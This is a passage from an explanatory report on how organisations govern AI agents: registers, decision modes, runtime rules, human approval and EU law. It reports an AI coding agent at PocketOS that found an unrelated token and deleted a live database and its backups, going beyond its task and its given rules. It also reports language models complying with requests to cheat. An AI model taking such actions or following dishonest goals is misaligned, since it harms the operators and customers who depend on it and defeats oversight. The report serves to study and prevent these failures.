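PwC Singapore, one of the case studies, divides responsibility in a similar way for a system that drafts parts of internal reports. One person owns the use case and is accountable for responsible use and proper human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, and the team that built the system maintains it and manages changes to its model. Specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

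IMDA is less strict than the forum about who can own an agent. It would let a company tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A named person is safer, because when a department splits in two, each half can reasonably believe the other owns the agent. If the agent is tied to a supervising agent, the company must still decide which person is responsible.

IMDA is more useful than the forum's profile when the agent comes from an outside supplier. It tells companies to check what their contracts say about security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers what the agent can do and how it handles data. They should also ask for technical features such as narrowly limited access keys and logs of the agent's actions. If the supplier can't provide these, the company should consider another product, build its own or give the agent less to do. The forum's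 profile depends on a technical description from the agent's developers, so it is less helpful if they refuse to supply one.

Suppliers can also add agents to software that an organisation already uses. The drugmaker MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, restricts such agents by default to the products they are built into. In accounts payable, an update to the accounting software might add an agent that nobody on the team asked for. The agent would still need an entry in the register and an owner.

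### Managers and log-ins at BNY

BNY calls its most advanced agents "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) explains that each can be a bundle of agents with a log-in and an email address. The bank had 134 digital employees and about 48,100 human staff in February 2026, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026). By May it had nearly 140 digital employees. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm* says that each digital employee has an employee number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

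BNY also limits what its digital employees can access. Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (July 2025) reported that the bank deployed them in specific teams and kept the data they could reach separate. A digital employee that found a flaw in software could write a fix, but a human manager had to approve it. BNY's first digital employee for payments has a single job. It reads the address on a cross-border payment and works out, for instance, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and sends the corrected payment to a person for review.

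Microsoft, which supplies software to BNY, reports that these checks now take less than 30 seconds, down from five or six minutes, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. Its account doesn't separate the effect of supervisors and log-ins from the effect of automating the work. But BNY shows that a large, heavily regulated bank can give well over 100 agents their own identities and supervisors.

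Other companies could copy this but leave out BNY's avatars and the label "digital employee", since the experiment by Wiles and colleagues gives good reason to avoid such labels. Companies should also check how much each supervisor oversees. Picker and Shah (2026) report in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* that Rachel Lewis, BNY's head of payment operations, oversees nine digital employees as well as thousands of people. She can hardly check all their work herself, so a register should also name whoever checks each agent's work.

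### When credentials allow more than the record

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching. He knew which agent it was and who had set it to work, so he would have learned nothing new from a register of agents.

According to Aquino, the agent was built with the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in a staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system, it found that its credentials did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume held by Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do so, it searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The token allowed any operation, including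 deletion, and the volume had the same name in the staging and live systems. The incident took nine seconds, and the rental businesses lost their reservation records.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that customers had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on the company's website, but a deletion request sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since recovered the data and extended the 48-hour period to requests sent by software.

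A register might have listed this agent as "staging only" because that was its task, even though its access extended further. Crane said that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but these were instructions and didn't stop the token from working. IMDA recommends access controls over instructions because they keep an agent from using a tool even if it ignores the rule against it.

The company therefore has to compare each entry in the register with what the agent can actually do. For the payment agent, IT would look for every password and key that the agent's account can read, including any in old files on shared drives. It would remove the ones the agent doesn't need, limit what the rest can do and set them to expire. Someone should then use the agent's account to try something forbidden, such as releasing a one-dollar payment to a test account. IMDA recommends such a test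 in its case study of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The team should repeat the test whenever the agent's access changes, because the register won't show whether someone has left a powerful key in a shared folder.

### Would a register alone be enough?

In *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*, Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) tried to answer this question for hospitals by designing a scheme called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management. It combines a register with limits on patient data, rules for settling conflicts between agents, real-time blocking of forbidden actions, and automatic removal of access when an agent is retired. They had no data from hospitals using the scheme, so they simulated it.

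The simulation covered three invented hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds, which began with 4, 10 and 22 agents respectively. In each of six simulated months, the program generated random problems, such as an agent losing its owner or reading patient data it did not need. Prakash and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each hospital under each of four arrangements: no governance, a register alone, a light version of a general US framework for AI risk, and the full scheme.

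The full scheme reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. It detected 68% of cases in which an agent saw too much patient data, compared with 9% for a register alone. It also detected 63% of conflicts between agents, compared with 4% for a register alone.

These detection rates mostly reproduce what the researchers assumed. They assumed that the full scheme, when working perfectly, would detect 78% to 92% of problems, depending on the type. They also assumed that it would be 50% effective in the first month and 97% effective by the sixth, an average of about 78%. Multiplying the two gives:

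78% × 78% ≈ 61%, and 78% × 92% ≈ 72%

Detection rates in the simulation ranged from 62% to 74%. The small difference probably arises because the hospitals had more agents in the later months, when the scheme worked better. The register did badly on patient data because Prakash and colleagues had assumed that it would detect very little there. All 105 of their statistical comparisons were significant, but with 1,000 runs for each arrangement, even a small difference in the assumptions would usually produce a significant result.

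The researchers also varied how often problems occurred and how quickly the number of agents grew. The full scheme still performed best, as expected, because these changes affected every arrangement. In a more revealing test, they assumed that the hospital's effort stalled and the scheme never became more than 74% effective. At the 400-bed hospital, monthly incidents per agent rose from 0.111 to 0.186. Prakash and colleagues say that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit. By their own figures, the loss is a little under half, since the rate with no governance works out at about 0.28.

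The simulation also assumes that each agent has a 5% chance of losing its owner every month, so about 46% would lose an owner within a year. A company can check this assumption more easily, and should expect fewer losses if its staff turnover is low.

Prakash and colleagues describe their results as projections and say that hospitals need to test the scheme in practice. Their argument for going beyond a register is still sound, because a register can show who owns an agent but can't stop the agent from opening a patient's file. PocketOS supports this argument better than the simulation does.

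### Why the organisation stays legally answerable

If an agent harms a customer or supplier, the organisation will usually have to answer for it, whoever the accountable owner is, and it can't avoid this by blaming the software.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a customer asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family, and it wrongly said that customers could apply for the discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded the customer about C$812, including interest and fees.

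The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning should worry a company whose agents send emails in its name. If the supplier agent uses the company's own email address to promise early payment, the supplier has good grounds to treat the promise as the company's.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars the same excuse. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person bringing the claim must still prove their case. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault.

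The last of these defences makes supplier contracts and records important. If a fault in the supplier's software made the payment agent send money to the wrong account, the company would want logs that show the fault and a contract that specifies who pays for it. The company's authorisation record would show what it had allowed the agent to do and who had approved it. But that record could also help the other side if, for example, it showed that the agent's review was nine months overdue.

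## Deciding which decisions stay with people

Each agent's authorisation record lists what the agent may do, what needs a person's approval and what it may never do. The company has to decide what belongs in each category. An agent with too much authority could make expensive mistakes in a single afternoon, but if too many decisions are kept for people, they have too little time for each one, like the manager with 36 seconds for each invoice.

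The company needs to go through the workflow decision by decision. Giving each agent a general level of trust doesn't help much, because one agent can make decisions with very different consequences. For example, the supplier agent asks for missing delivery notes, where a mistake does almost no harm, but it could also promise to pay a supplier early.

### Grading decisions and choosing a mode

The team begins by listing every decision in the workflow. Someone who does the work should help, because a process chart may show "check invoice" as one box, while a clerk knows that it includes deciding whether a 3% price difference matters. The team then grades each decision by asking:

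- How much harm could one wrong decision do, to the company or to anyone else?
- Can the company undo the decision, and at what cost?
- Does it affect a person's rights, for example over their job or pay?
- Could a reviewer spot a wrong answer without redoing all the work?

The answers point to one of five modes.

| Mode | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides | Finds information on request, without recommending an outcome | Makes the decision and carries it out |
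| Agent proposes | Recommends an outcome and gives reasons | Chooses an outcome and carries it out |
| Agent acts after approval | Prepares the action, stops at a checkpoint, and completes it if a person approves | Approves or refuses that action |
| Agent acts and reports | Completes the action and records it | Checks a sample afterwards and reverses mistakes |
| Agent may not act | Nothing, because its log-in doesn't allow the action | Handles the whole step |

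A person should make any decision that seriously affects someone's rights, however little money is involved. An agent is not allowed to act if a mistake would do serious damage and be hard to undo and hard to spot. When mistakes would do little damage and are easy to find and reverse, the agent can act and report what it did.

The other two modes, proposing and acting after approval, suit decisions where a mistake would matter but a reviewer could catch it. Proposing is safer for moving money because the agent doesn't have the access to do it. An agent that acts after approval has that access all along, so a faulty checkpoint could let it act without approval.

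When the answers point to different modes, the team can start with the stricter one and relax it after reviewing the agent's work. The World Economic Forum similarly advises organisations to start with workflows where errors are reversible and do little damage.

### Eight decisions in accounts payable

Here is how the invented team might grade eight of its decisions. The grades are illustrative.

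| Decision | Possible harm | Can the company undo it? | Effect on a person's rights | Ease of checking | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear an invoice that matches its order and delivery note | Low | Yes, until payment | None | Easy | Agent acts and reports |
| Ask a supplier for a missing document | Low | Mostly | None | Easy | Agent acts and reports |
| Accept a price above the one on the order | Medium | Yes, until payment | None | Moderate | Agent proposes |
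| Agree to pay a supplier early | Medium | Not easily | None | Easy | Agent acts after approval |
| Release a payment | High | Sometimes | None | Easy if the file is complete | Agent proposes |
| Change a supplier's bank details | High | Not after a payment to a fraudster | Usually none | Hard | Agent may not act |
| Stop using a self-employed supplier | Medium | Partly | May affect their livelihood | Hard | Person decides |
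| Refer a clerk for investigation over a false invoice | High | No | Job and reputation | Hard | Person decides |

Bank details get the strictest mode because of a common fraud, in which someone emails in a supplier's name to say that its account has changed and attaches a convincing letter. A clerk can check by ringing the supplier on a number already on file. If an agent edits the record based on the email alone, payments meant for the supplier will go to the fraudster.

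Clearing a matched invoice is low-risk only because a person later releases the payment. If the company automated the release, it would have to reassess the risk of clearing invoices.

The grades are also based on ordinary cases. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) suggest that when a case is unfamiliar, companies should change who decides. In their example, AI inspects paintwork in a car factory. It can accept or reject familiar parts on its own, but a person should check its decisions on a new kind of part. In accounts payable, a new supplier's first invoice could go to a clerk even if it matches the order exactly.

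Marx and colleagues also consider how clear the goal is and how many options there are. Paint inspection has a clear goal and two options. Choosing a site for a new factory has a huge number of options and consequences that the company can't easily reverse, so Marx and colleagues would let AI screen locations but not make the whole decision. They set out a position but don't test it.

### The HAIF scheme

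*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) offers a more detailed scheme, the Human–AI Integration Framework, mainly for teams that plan their work in short cycles. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done that kind of task before. A table converts the ratings into one of four tiers. In tier 1, a person does the work with some help from AI. In tier 2, the AI produces the work and a person reviews all of it before delivery. In tier 3, people check a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no past data. In tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit the work occasionally. Teams can also mark a task "AI-restricted", which excludes AI from it.

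Every piece of AI work has a named human owner, whatever its tier. The scheme requires full review of any task where an error would be serious, even if the task is well defined, easy to verify and one the AI has long done well. Bara recommends at least three successful cycles before a task moves from tier 1 to tier 2, then five more for tier 3 and eight more for tier 4. With two-week cycles, moving from tier 1 to tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. Any team member can immediately move a task to a lower tier after a critical error.

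Slow promotion and fast demotion are worth copying, since teams under pressure are more likely to give an agent too much freedom than too little. But Bara hasn't tested the scheme in the field and describes its thresholds as estimates. The table also has no entry for seven of the 36 combinations of definition, ease of verification and track record. One missing combination is a well-defined, easily verified task that the AI has only begun to do well, which must be common with new agents. In an example Bara invented, a team gives an agent more freedom on a documentation update than any entry in the table would allow, and the result needs heavy revision.

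HAIF does not rate rights or reversibility separately. It counts them only as part of how serious an error would be, so referring a clerk for investigation could get the same rating as making a large payment. The five modes treat these two decisions differently, because an excellent record on payments does not justify letting an agent decide whether to investigate someone.

### Who may decide and who really does

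In the table of eight decisions, a person releases every payment, but in practice that person may accept whatever the agent has prepared. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

They model a superior and a subordinate choosing a project. The superior finds out what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't know them, she approves the subordinate's suggestion, because her own guess could easily be worse. Her expected payoff is therefore:

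E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of finding out

A superior can expect the subordinate's preferred project to earn some fraction of the profit she would get from her own. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, where E is the share that the superior properly examines and e is the share for which the subordinate has a proposal ready. If an accounts-payable manager properly examines one payment in ten, and the payment agent always has a proposal ready, the agent has real authority over 90% of payments, even though the manager formally decides all of them.

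In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to having too little information, but only while α is positive, meaning that the subordinate's suggestions are on average good for the superior. That may stop being true if a fraudster's email has misled the agent, so a manager who doesn't have time to examine an unusual payment should hold it.

Aghion and Tirole find that real authority shifts to subordinates when managers are overloaded or decisions are urgent. They also find that a firm always benefits from overloading its managers somewhat, because subordinates show more initiative when they know their boss is too busy to overrule them. AI agents don't need this incentive, so a company has no such reason to overload the people who approve an agent's work.

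"Contingent delegation" resembles the mode in which an agent acts and reports. The subordinate goes ahead without permission, and the superior can reverse the decision later at a cost. She does so only if the mistake costs more than the reversal. This mode therefore gives little protection when a decision is expensive to reverse, as it would be after a promise to a supplier.

A company can roughly gauge who has real authority by counting how often people overruled an agent in the past six months, as People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests. At the invented team's rate, people would have handled 12,000 escalated invoices in that time. If they had never rejected an agent's proposal, the company should find out whether anyone felt able to.

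### When a check pays for itself

Checking takes time, so the company also needs to know which mistakes are worth looking for. Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that a checker catches the error, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c and still loses money on the errors that the checker misses:

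p × L × (1 − d) + c

The check pays when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × L × d > c

Suppose the team handles invoices for the company's Irish subsidiary. A check takes five minutes of a clerk's time at €48 an hour, so it costs €4. If 1% of invoices are wrong and the clerk catches 60% of the errors, the check saves money on average when a missed error would cost the company more than €4 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or about €667. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change. All the figures are illustrative.

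| Case | Chance of error | Share of errors caught | Cost of check | Check pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper check | 1% | 60% | €4 | €667 |
| Tired or distracted checker | 1% | 20% | €4 | €2,000 |
| Exact matches, with fewer errors | 0.1% | 60% | €4 | €6,667 |
| 36-second glance | 1% | 2% | €0.48 | €2,400 |

The glance takes about an eighth of the effort of a proper check, but it catches less for that effort. The team might do better to check fewer invoices properly.

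L is the loss from the mistake, which may be much less than the invoice total. A company that pays an honest supplier €5,000 twice will probably get the second payment back and lose only some staff time, but if it pays €5,000 to a fraudster, it may lose the full amount. The team should therefore work out separate thresholds for different kinds of mistake.

The rule fails when a mistake harms people outside the company, because it counts only the company's losses. It would support checking less often for a wrongly rejected €300 invoice than for a wrongly accepted €3,000 one, even if the €300 was a self-employed cleaner's rent. It also fails when a disaster is possible but very unlikely, because it treats that risk like a small, regular expense. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing €5 million has an expected cost of €500. A check that detects 60% of such errors would save €300 on average, so the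 rule would reject it if it cost €400, even if losing €5 million would close the company.

One fault can also affect many cases at once. Suppose an update makes the matching agent misread decimal commas, and the company overpays 300 invoices by €500 each, or €150,000 in total. Each loss is below €667, so nobody checks these invoices. A random check of 2% of invoices would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one of the 300 errors, if checkers catch 60% of the errors they look at. Checking 2% of the 8,000 invoices that the agents finish alone each month would cost €640.

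Random checks also show whether p is still 1%. Without them, nobody would know if the agent was getting worse at small invoices. They make fraud harder for someone who has noticed that bills for €650 always go through.

### Harm from a series of acceptable steps

A careful reviewer can miss a problem if they review one action at a time. Suppose the supplier agent reads supplier A's confidential price list to answer a query. Later in the same task, it drafts an email asking supplier B to match a price of €14 a unit. The email looks like ordinary bargaining, and the reviewer approves it without knowing that €14 is A's price. The agent was allowed to read the list and a person approved the email, but the company has still leaked A's confidential price.

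Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many of the violations that matter to organisations take this form. They propose checking each new action against the agent's path, meaning the steps it has already taken in the task. A rule in their scheme is a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the chance that the action would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a simple case that considers only the agent and the type of action, so it can prevent the price leak only by blocking the agent from reading any prices or sending any emails. Written instructions make a bad path less likely but don't block it.

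Most of the useful rules of this kind are simple. To prevent the price leak, the company could hold any email to a supplier if the agent has read another supplier's prices during the same task, and show the reviewer both steps. It could also add up everything the agents propose to pay one supplier in a day. Three drafts of €1,900 would then count as €5,700 and exceed a €2,000 limit, even though each draft is below it.

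To prevent harm, the software has to check an action before it happens. If it only reads the logs afterwards, it can report that an email leaked a price but can't stop the email from being sent. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new rules in a log-only mode first, because a rule that seems reasonable on its own may block a lot of useful work.

They combine the rules by calculating the chance that an action breaks at least one of them:

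v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × …

Three rules that each give a score of 10% produce a combined score of about 27%. The formula is accurate only if the rules are independent, and two rules that react to the same email are not. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up to block an action, and that current scores measure seriousness more than probability. Simple yes-or-no rules avoid most of these problems. The paper contains no experiments, and all three researchers are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind, but their point about sequences holds regardless of the software's commercial success.

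### Why an agent can't pass on authority it lacks

A harmful sequence may also involve more than one agent. The supplier agent needs approval before it can promise early payment, but it might ask the payment agent to draft the payment for tomorrow instead. The World Economic Forum's rule would prohibit this, because an agent called on by another may do only what both have permission to do.

To apply the rule, the payment agent's software has to check who authorised the original request and what that permission covered. An approval should also cover only the exact action the person saw. If a manager approves a payment of €1,900 to one bank account, a change to the amount or the account needs a new approval.

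Kaptein and colleagues say it is still unclear how much information about a second agent's work should go back to the first. At a minimum, they want the record to show how sensitive the data was and whether either agent crossed a barrier between teams. HAIF doesn't cover agents that delegate to each other, but Bara expects each agent in a chain would need its own tier and a human supervisor.

### Goals, rules and dishonesty

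Someone also has to set the agent's goal. A finance director might tell the supplier agent to "get as many credits from suppliers as possible", without saying how. The agent could then complain that goods were damaged when they had arrived in perfect condition.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines how people use this kind of vagueness. Participants saw ten die rolls and reported the results. For each roll, they earned as many cents as the number reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple computer program. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people, then repeated it with 801 who could choose whether to delegate.

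| How people reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote an explicit rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a goal between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The figure of 15% may exaggerate the effect of goals. The goal dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so someone choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the reported rolls, and their main findings held. It therefore seems safe to conclude that vague goals made dishonesty easier, but not that 85% of managers would use them to cheat. The stakes were also small, at no more than 60 cents.

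In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and this share did not clearly differ between human and AI agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, even though they earned more by complying.

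Those models are old by December 2026, and newer ones may refuse more often. The finding about the people giving instructions is less likely to be outdated. An employer also can't assume an agent will object to a bad instruction as a clerk might.

The researchers tried adding reminders to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on most of the models. The most effective reminder explicitly prohibited misreporting the die rolls and came at the end of the person's own request, but even that didn't always work.

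Agents are most useful when nobody can specify every step, so a company can't replace all their goals with rules, but it can add prohibitions to each goal. The supplier agent could be told to resolve billing errors but forbidden to claim that goods are missing or damaged unless the delivery record shows it. Where possible, software should enforce this rule by requiring the agent to link any such claim to that record. A person should choose the goal, and the authorisation record should name that person.

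### Decisions that the law reserves for people

The Irish subsidiary also has to follow EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about people that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

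Article 22 doesn't apply to most invoice decisions because they concern companies. It could apply to dropping a self-employed supplier if that person lost much of their income as a result. The case would be even clearer if an agent suspended a clerk over a false invoice.

Adding a human signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. In effect, the court considered who had real authority over the decision. A company that says its agent only makes proposals should therefore be able to show that people sometimes reach a different conclusion.

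The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this would replace what is now a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early compromise draft from the member states dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that they must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026.

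Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and step in when necessary. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026), so the August 2026 start date given in many guides, including the paper by Kaptein and colleagues, is out of date.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | What it means for the invented team |
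|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies | People should make decisions that seriously affect a clerk or a self-employed supplier |
| AI Act Article 14, stand-alone high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Probably doesn't cover ordinary invoice matching |
| AI Act Article 14, AI built into regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Not relevant |
| AI Act duty on AI literacy | Applies | Staff who use the agents need to understand them well enough |
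| AI Act Article 50, on transparency | Mostly applies | People who deal directly with the supplier agent should know that it is AI, unless this is obvious |

The EU AI Act's literacy duty still applies to both providers and the organisations that use AI, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms. The Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*.

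The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the stand-alone high-risk areas. Checking a company's invoices isn't on that list, but a new use of the same agent might be. If the company started using the matching agent to score clerks on their mistakes and help decide who gets promoted, it would probably be running a high-risk employment system and would have to prepare for the December 2027 rules.

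## Making human approval a real decision

The accounts-payable team now reserves some decisions for people, such as releasing every payment and approving any promise to pay a supplier early. Software can hold a payment until someone clicks "approve", but it can't make that person read the invoice first.

### How approval becomes a formality

Lack of time is the most obvious problem, as it was for the manager with 36 seconds per invoice. But an approver with plenty of time may still know too little. Suppose the agent's summary reads "price increase accepted by buyer". To check this instead of relying on the summary, a clerk needs to see the buyer's email and know whether that buyer is authorised to accept a higher price.

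*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of ways to run agents that write software, points out that an approver can also arrive too late or have no authority to stop the work. Even formal authority may not be enough. If a payment file reaches a clerk ten minutes before the bank's cut-off, and the last colleague who delayed one got an angry call from the finance director, the clerk will probably release it.

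Reviewers can also miss errors because they are rare. After 200 correct invoices in a row, it is hard to read the next one as if it might be wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when the evidence points the other way. *The Institutional Window* (2026), a paper on liability and human skills, cites a 2023 experiment with people reading medical scans. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI suggested it, but only 19.8% of the time when the AI suggested a wrong one, even though they had the scan in front of them.

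A better AI may make people more careless. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes an account of an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job applications. Recruiters with a high-quality AI reportedly made worse decisions than those with a poorer AI or none.

People don't always defer to AI, though. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists. The AI alone beat about three-quarters of the radiologists, yet those who could use it did no better on average than those who couldn't. The radiologists with access to the AI gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. An approver can therefore hold up good invoices as well as accept bad ones.

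### How many cases two people can check

Suppose the company replaces the overloaded manager with two approvers, who each have 100 hours a month for reviewing. (The figures are illustrative.) The time available for each case is:

2 approvers × 100 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 2,000 cases = 6 minutes

Two approvers who share 2,000 cases a month have six minutes for each, which is just enough for a proper check of about five minutes. If the number of cases doubles to 4,000, they have only three minutes for each. They can properly check 2,400 cases a month, so the other 1,600 would get a glance or nothing.

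Six minutes is also only an average. If a tenth of the 2,000 cases are difficult and take 20 minutes each, that leaves about four and a half minutes for each of the other 1,800. If half of the month's cases arrive in the last five working days, the approvers have three minutes for each of those, even though the monthly average is still six.

The review time can halve without anyone deciding to cut it. The company might add a second supplier agent or take over a competitor's suppliers, which would add cases to the queue. Someone should therefore repeat the calculation before any change that could send more cases to people.

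### Why a sensible person might stop checking

Even an approver with enough time has to make an effort, and may reasonably doubt that it is worth it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses how often to hand a task to AI (d) and how hard to check the result (s), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance that the final result is right is:

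(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

Here p_w is the worker's accuracy, p_a is the AI's, and φ(s) is the chance that a check with effort s reveals an AI error. The first term covers tasks the worker does herself, the second covers tasks the AI gets right, and the third covers AI errors she finds and corrects.

The worker weighs this chance against her own effort. Her best choice is almost always to hand over everything or nothing, so the model has three patterns of work: doing the task by hand, handing it over and checking the result, and handing it over unchecked. A small improvement in the AI can move her abruptly from one pattern to another.

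In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time on her own, and a right result is worth 14 units more to her than a wrong one. Suppose that doing the task by hand takes 1.25 units of effort and that she is poor at spotting AI errors. If the AI is right 65% of the time, handing over the task lowers the value she can expect from the result by 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 units. That is more than the effort she would save, so she does the task herself. If the AI improves to 67%, the loss is only 14 × 0.08 = 1.12 units, which is less than the effort saved, so she hands over every task and checks none of them. The share of right results then falls from 75% to 67%, even though the AI has improved. She is slightly better off, but her employer, which values a right result at 26 units, is worse off.

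This drop in quality can happen only if the worker was more accurate than the AI to begin with. If the matching agent is better than the clerks at routine invoices, the company may still gain from leaving the agent's work unchecked, although it will miss errors that a check would have caught.

The model is also mostly theory. Huang and colleagues apply it to one clinician, as an illustration rather than a test. The clinician diagnosed 38 cases, getting 17 right alone and 15 right with AI, which took about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and the model predicts that this clinician would do best to work without the AI.

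A tight time limit can rule out thorough checking altogether and push workers towards handing over tasks with little or no checking. So if the number of cases doubles and the time for each one falls from six minutes to three, some approvers might decide that a check isn't worth starting.

### Why better agents make checking more expensive

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, a 2025 working paper by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. An employer usually can't see how carefully someone checks an AI's work, so it has to judge them by results. When the AI is nearly always right, the results look good whether or not anyone checked, and it becomes expensive to give people enough reason to check carefully.

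Suppose again that a check costs €4 of a clerk's time and effort and finds 60% of errors. If the clerk gets a reward for each error she catches, checking is worth her while when:

reward > €4 ÷ (error rate × 0.6)

This resembles the earlier rule for when a check is worth doing, but with the clerk's reward in place of the company's loss. The table also shows the cost if the company instead pays the clerk for every invoice that ends up correct.

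| | 5% of invoices wrong | 0.5% of invoices wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a check finds an error | 3% | 0.3% |
| Reward needed per caught error | About €133 | About €1,333 |
| Average cost per invoice, paying for caught errors | €4 | €4 |
| Average cost per invoice, paying for correct results | About €131 | About €1,331 |

The last row is so expensive because the company pays for nearly every invoice, including all those that were right before the clerk looked. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that if pay depends only on whether final results are right, the pay needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. For the simplest payment schemes, it grows at least tenfold when the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous level, as it does in the table.

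Paying only for caught errors keeps the average cost at €4 per invoice, but a clerk who checked 1,000 invoices a month at the lower error rate would earn the €1,333 reward only about three times. A reward that large would also give her a good reason to report errors that weren't there.

Wharton lists some uncomfortable options for companies in this position: limit their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people more engaged. Bastani and Cachon see a better option in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look for mistakes.

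The theory leaves out a lot about real offices. Most accounts clerks earn a salary, and many would check a suspicious invoice out of professional pride or because they don't want to explain a fraud to the police. A company shouldn't use these sums to set bonuses, but it also shouldn't expect people to keep checking carefully just because they did when the agent was worse.

### What people do when an agent asks for approval

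The most detailed field data cover programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the default setting made users approve each action. The first two rows below come from Claude Code, and the third covers agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

| Measure | Newer users or simpler tasks | Experienced users or harder tasks |
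|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which users let the agent act without any approvals | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that users interrupted | 5% | About 9% |
| Agent actions with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. Experienced users' interruptions support this conclusion to some extent, but these users may also interrupt because they give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic also advises governments against requiring approval for every action.

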